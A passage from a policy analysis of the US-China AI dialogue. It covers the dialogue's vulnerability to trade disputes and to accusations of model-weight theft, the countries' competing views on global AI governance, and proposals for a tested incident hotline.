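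The dialogue is also vulnerable because it is connected to trade. The trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect new American chip restrictions and the unfinished tariff deal to strain relations. An accusation of weight theft could easily lead Beijing to suspend the AI dialogue just when both governments needed to talk, as it suspended the cyber working group after the 2014 indictments.

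Broader rules are unlikely to fill the gap soon. China wants the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026), while Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed global AI regulation (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). IFP proposes using the bilateral dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI abilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. That will take years, but in the meantime the two governments could name the officials who answer the incident line, test it every month, and agree that neither will suspend it during a dispute over spying.
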